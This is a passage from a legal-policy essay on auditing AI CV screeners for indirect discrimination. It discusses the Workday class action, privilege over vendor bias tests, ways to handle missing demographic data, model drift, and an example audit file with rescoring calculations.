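In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected in a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because more than 11,500 organisations use the software, each switches on and configures its own features, and recruiters at each one decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

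This is the earlier problem of a hundred employers licensing one model and choosing their own cut-offs. Workday has a good point about the cut-offs, because it can't easily answer for a recruiter who ignores everyone rated below "strong". The point is weaker for the score itself. If Candidate Skills Match underrates older people's skills, it could do so at every employer that switches it on, and only Workday can correct the score. An auditor should therefore test the vendor's score separately from how each employer uses it.

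### What plaintiffs can obtain

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests and the records of people who applied for jobs with its customers, both of which would have helped to show a disparity. A magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* explains that the court found the data protected by attorney–client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests its product while withholding the results from people who say the product harmed them.

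This rule has some merit, because a company that expects opponents to read every bad result may decide not to look for any. But secrecy can also hurt the defendant, since a company that wants a court to believe its tests will generally have to disclose them. The disadvantage is greater in Europe, where the employer has to prove justification and, under the *Danfoss* ruling on unexplained pay supplements, a lack of transparency can count against it. A European company whose only evidence is a confidential test may have no evidence it is willing to show the judge.

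The plaintiffs could not get the applicant records for a different reason. Under Workday's contract, customers own their data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the court found that Workday did not control it. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. The court encouraged everyone involved to resolve the matter among themselves.

The court did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the workforce statistics it prepares for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. According to Maatman and colleagues, the judge thought these statistics could show what Workday knew about possible disparities.

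According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues in the dispute over the age group that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

This second observation is weaker evidence than it seems. People join a lawsuit about rejection because they were rejected, so their accounts will look alike whether or not the software had any effect. Most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruitment system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 8 offers per 100 applications.

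Comparing an employer's shortlists before and after it switched a feature on could still be a good test. Suppose an employer shortlisted 20% of younger and 18% of older applicants in the year before, and 20% and 12% in the year after. The gap would have grown from 2 to 8 percentage points. If the jobs, recruiters and applicants had stayed much the same, the feature would be the likely cause. This calculation requires the date of the switch, the shortlists and the applicants' ages, and no single party in the case seems to have all three.

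European applicants have another way to get information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, as Grazioso and colleagues note. The explanation must be good enough to let the person contest the decision. It could reveal that a screener deducts points for employment gaps, but the applicant would still need another source for how many women and men lost points.

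### Missing data on protected characteristics

An employer that never asks about ethnicity, age or disability can't directly compare groups. It could invite applicants to answer a voluntary survey, stored apart from their applications, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. For example, an applicant with a hidden disability has an obvious reason to leave the disability question blank.

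Auditors sometimes infer ethnicity or sex from names instead. Mistakes in the inference usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 38%, the groups are the same size, and the software assigns 85% of each group correctly. The group it labels A then contains 15% of people from B, and vice versa:

measured rate for A = 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 38% = 48.2%

measured rate for B = 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 38% = 39.8%

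The measured gap is 8.4 points, although the true gap is 12. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it by dividing the measured gap by 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the screener's decisions. People with names typical of another group may well have different education and careers from the rest of their own group, in which case the corrected gap could be too large or too small.

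When the contested practice is a known rule, an auditor may not need applicants' data. The Greek judges used the heights of the general population to assess the minimum height for police. Similarly, a labour force survey could show how many women and men in an occupation have taken more than six months off. This method works for a single rule that anyone can read, but not for a model that combines hundreds of features, because national statistics include no equivalent measure.

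### Applicants and models that change

An audit covers the applicants and the model of a particular period. In the earlier CV screener example, 30% of women and 12% of men had a long employment gap, so women were 2.5 times as likely to lose points. If mass redundancies raised the figures to 36% and 24%, the ratio would fall to 1.5 without any change to the software. A campaign to recruit parents returning to work could raise the ratio again.

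Dussert uses the phrase "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system still complies with the law if it once passed an assessment. She proposes scoring a system's outputs continuously with several model judges, each assigned to one area of law, and bringing in a person when the judges disagree. Article 9 of the AI Act supports her general point, since it will require risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. But her judges score one output at a time, so they would probably miss indirect discrimination.

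Frequent monitoring increases the chance of a false alarm. An employer that tests for a gap every month at the conventional 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if no gap exists (1 − 0.95¹²). It could set a stricter level for the monthly check and run a full test each year or whenever the vendor changes the model.

Applicants also adapt to the screener. Dussert cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues covering 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. The study found that language models preferred applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of between 67% and 82%. An employer whose screener runs on one company's model may therefore favour applicants who used that company's chatbot. If older or disabled people use it less, the practice could put them at a particular disadvantage even though nobody designed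 it. An audit done before such chatbots existed would not have tested for this effect.

### General-purpose models

A recruiter can also paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. The chatbot's developer may have tested it for bias, but not with that prompt, those vacancies or that number of places. In a discrimination claim, the contested practice would be everything that produced the list: the model, the prompt, the CVs and the recruiter's habit of reading only the first ten.

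The AI Act deals with this partly by shifting responsibility. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with a provider's duties. An employer could then be responsible for a system whose training data it has never seen, though it could still test how the system performs on the employer's own vacancies.

Supervision will also be divided. The European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority to supervise many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. National authorities will continue to supervise other companies that use those systems. If a model developer sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office may examine the tool while a national regulator examines an employer's use of it.

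An employer can make the audit manageable by requiring recruiters to use one approved prompt and one dated version of the model, and to log every list. Otherwise, two recruiters may be following different practices that no one has tested.

### An audit file for a CV screener

The table sets out a file for the screener that deducts points for employment gaps longer than six months. The people named under "Who decides" would decide in a European dispute. Before any dispute, the company should name one person to answer each question provisionally and record the reasons.

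| Legal element | Evidence to collect | Tool that can help | Who decides | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested practice | The deduction, the cut-off, the model version, and who set each | Rescoring the same CVs without the deduction | The claimant chooses, and the tribunal checks that the description is realistic | A new model, prompt, cut-off or use |
| Group and comparison pool | Everyone who applied where the screener ran, by sex, age, ethnicity and disability where known | Conditional demographic disparity, reported with and without conditioning on role | The tribunal, starting from the practice | A claim about another group or another stage of hiring |
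| Particular disadvantage | Counts of people marked down and rejected in each period | Ratios of pass rates and failure rates, with margins of error | The tribunal, without a fixed threshold | A gap that grows or persists, or better data on the groups |
| Disadvantage to the claimant | Her score, its breakdown and the cut-off that day | Rescoring her CV | The tribunal | Evidence that she failed for an unrelated reason |
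| Legitimate aim | A dated record of why the company introduced the deduction | A comparison of the stated aim with the model's target | The tribunal | Use of the screener for a different kind of job |
| Suitability | The study of past recruits, with its sample size and its measure of performance | A validation study on recent recruits, and a check for biased labels | The tribunal, helped by experts | New applicants, new duties or doubts about the labels |
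| Necessity | Every alternative considered, including asking applicants about gaps, and the results of any trial | A search for less discriminatory models, a trial without the screener, and a language model to suggest further options | The tribunal | A new alternative, or one that has become cheaper |
| Balance | How many people lose out, what they lose, and what dropping the deduction would cost | Comparison with decided cases, and interviews with rejected applicants | The tribunal | Adoption of the same screener by other employers in the field |

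A file prepared for US law would differ most in the row on necessity, because the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. The company would still want to search for alternatives itself, so that it learns of any before the plaintiff's expert does.

Rescoring appears twice because an auditor can do it with software but not with a human recruiter. Suppose 2,000 women and 2,000 men applied, and the screener shortlisted 620 women and 780 men. The auditor switches off the deduction, keeps the cut-off and runs the same CVs again. The screener now shortlists 760 women and 840 men.

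| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | 620 of 2,000 (31%) | 780 of 2,000 (39%) | 8 points |
| Without the deduction | 760 of 2,000 (38%) | 840 of 2,000 (42%) | 4 points |

The deduction kept 140 women and 60 men off the shortlist and accounts for half the gap. Something else in the screener causes the other half, and the company needs to find it and open a second file. If recruiters could interview only 1,400 people, the auditor would have to raise the cut-off in the second run to keep the shortlist the same length, and the result might change.

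The auditor can do this only if someone has kept the CVs, the settings and the old version of the model. Data protection law limits how long an employer may keep CVs, and a vendor may replace its model without notice. An employer's contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of updates, provide access to past versions, break down each score, and help if an applicant complains. Otherwise, the vendor and its customers may each send plaintiffs to the other, as in *Mobley*.

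A model judge can check the file for omissions but, for the reasons given earlier, should not decide whether the deduction is proportionate. Someone also has to watch for legal developments that require adding to the file. A company that had examined its employment-gap rule only for sex discrimination would have had to reopen the file in June 2026, when Judge Lin allowed the claim that employment gaps can be a proxy for disability.
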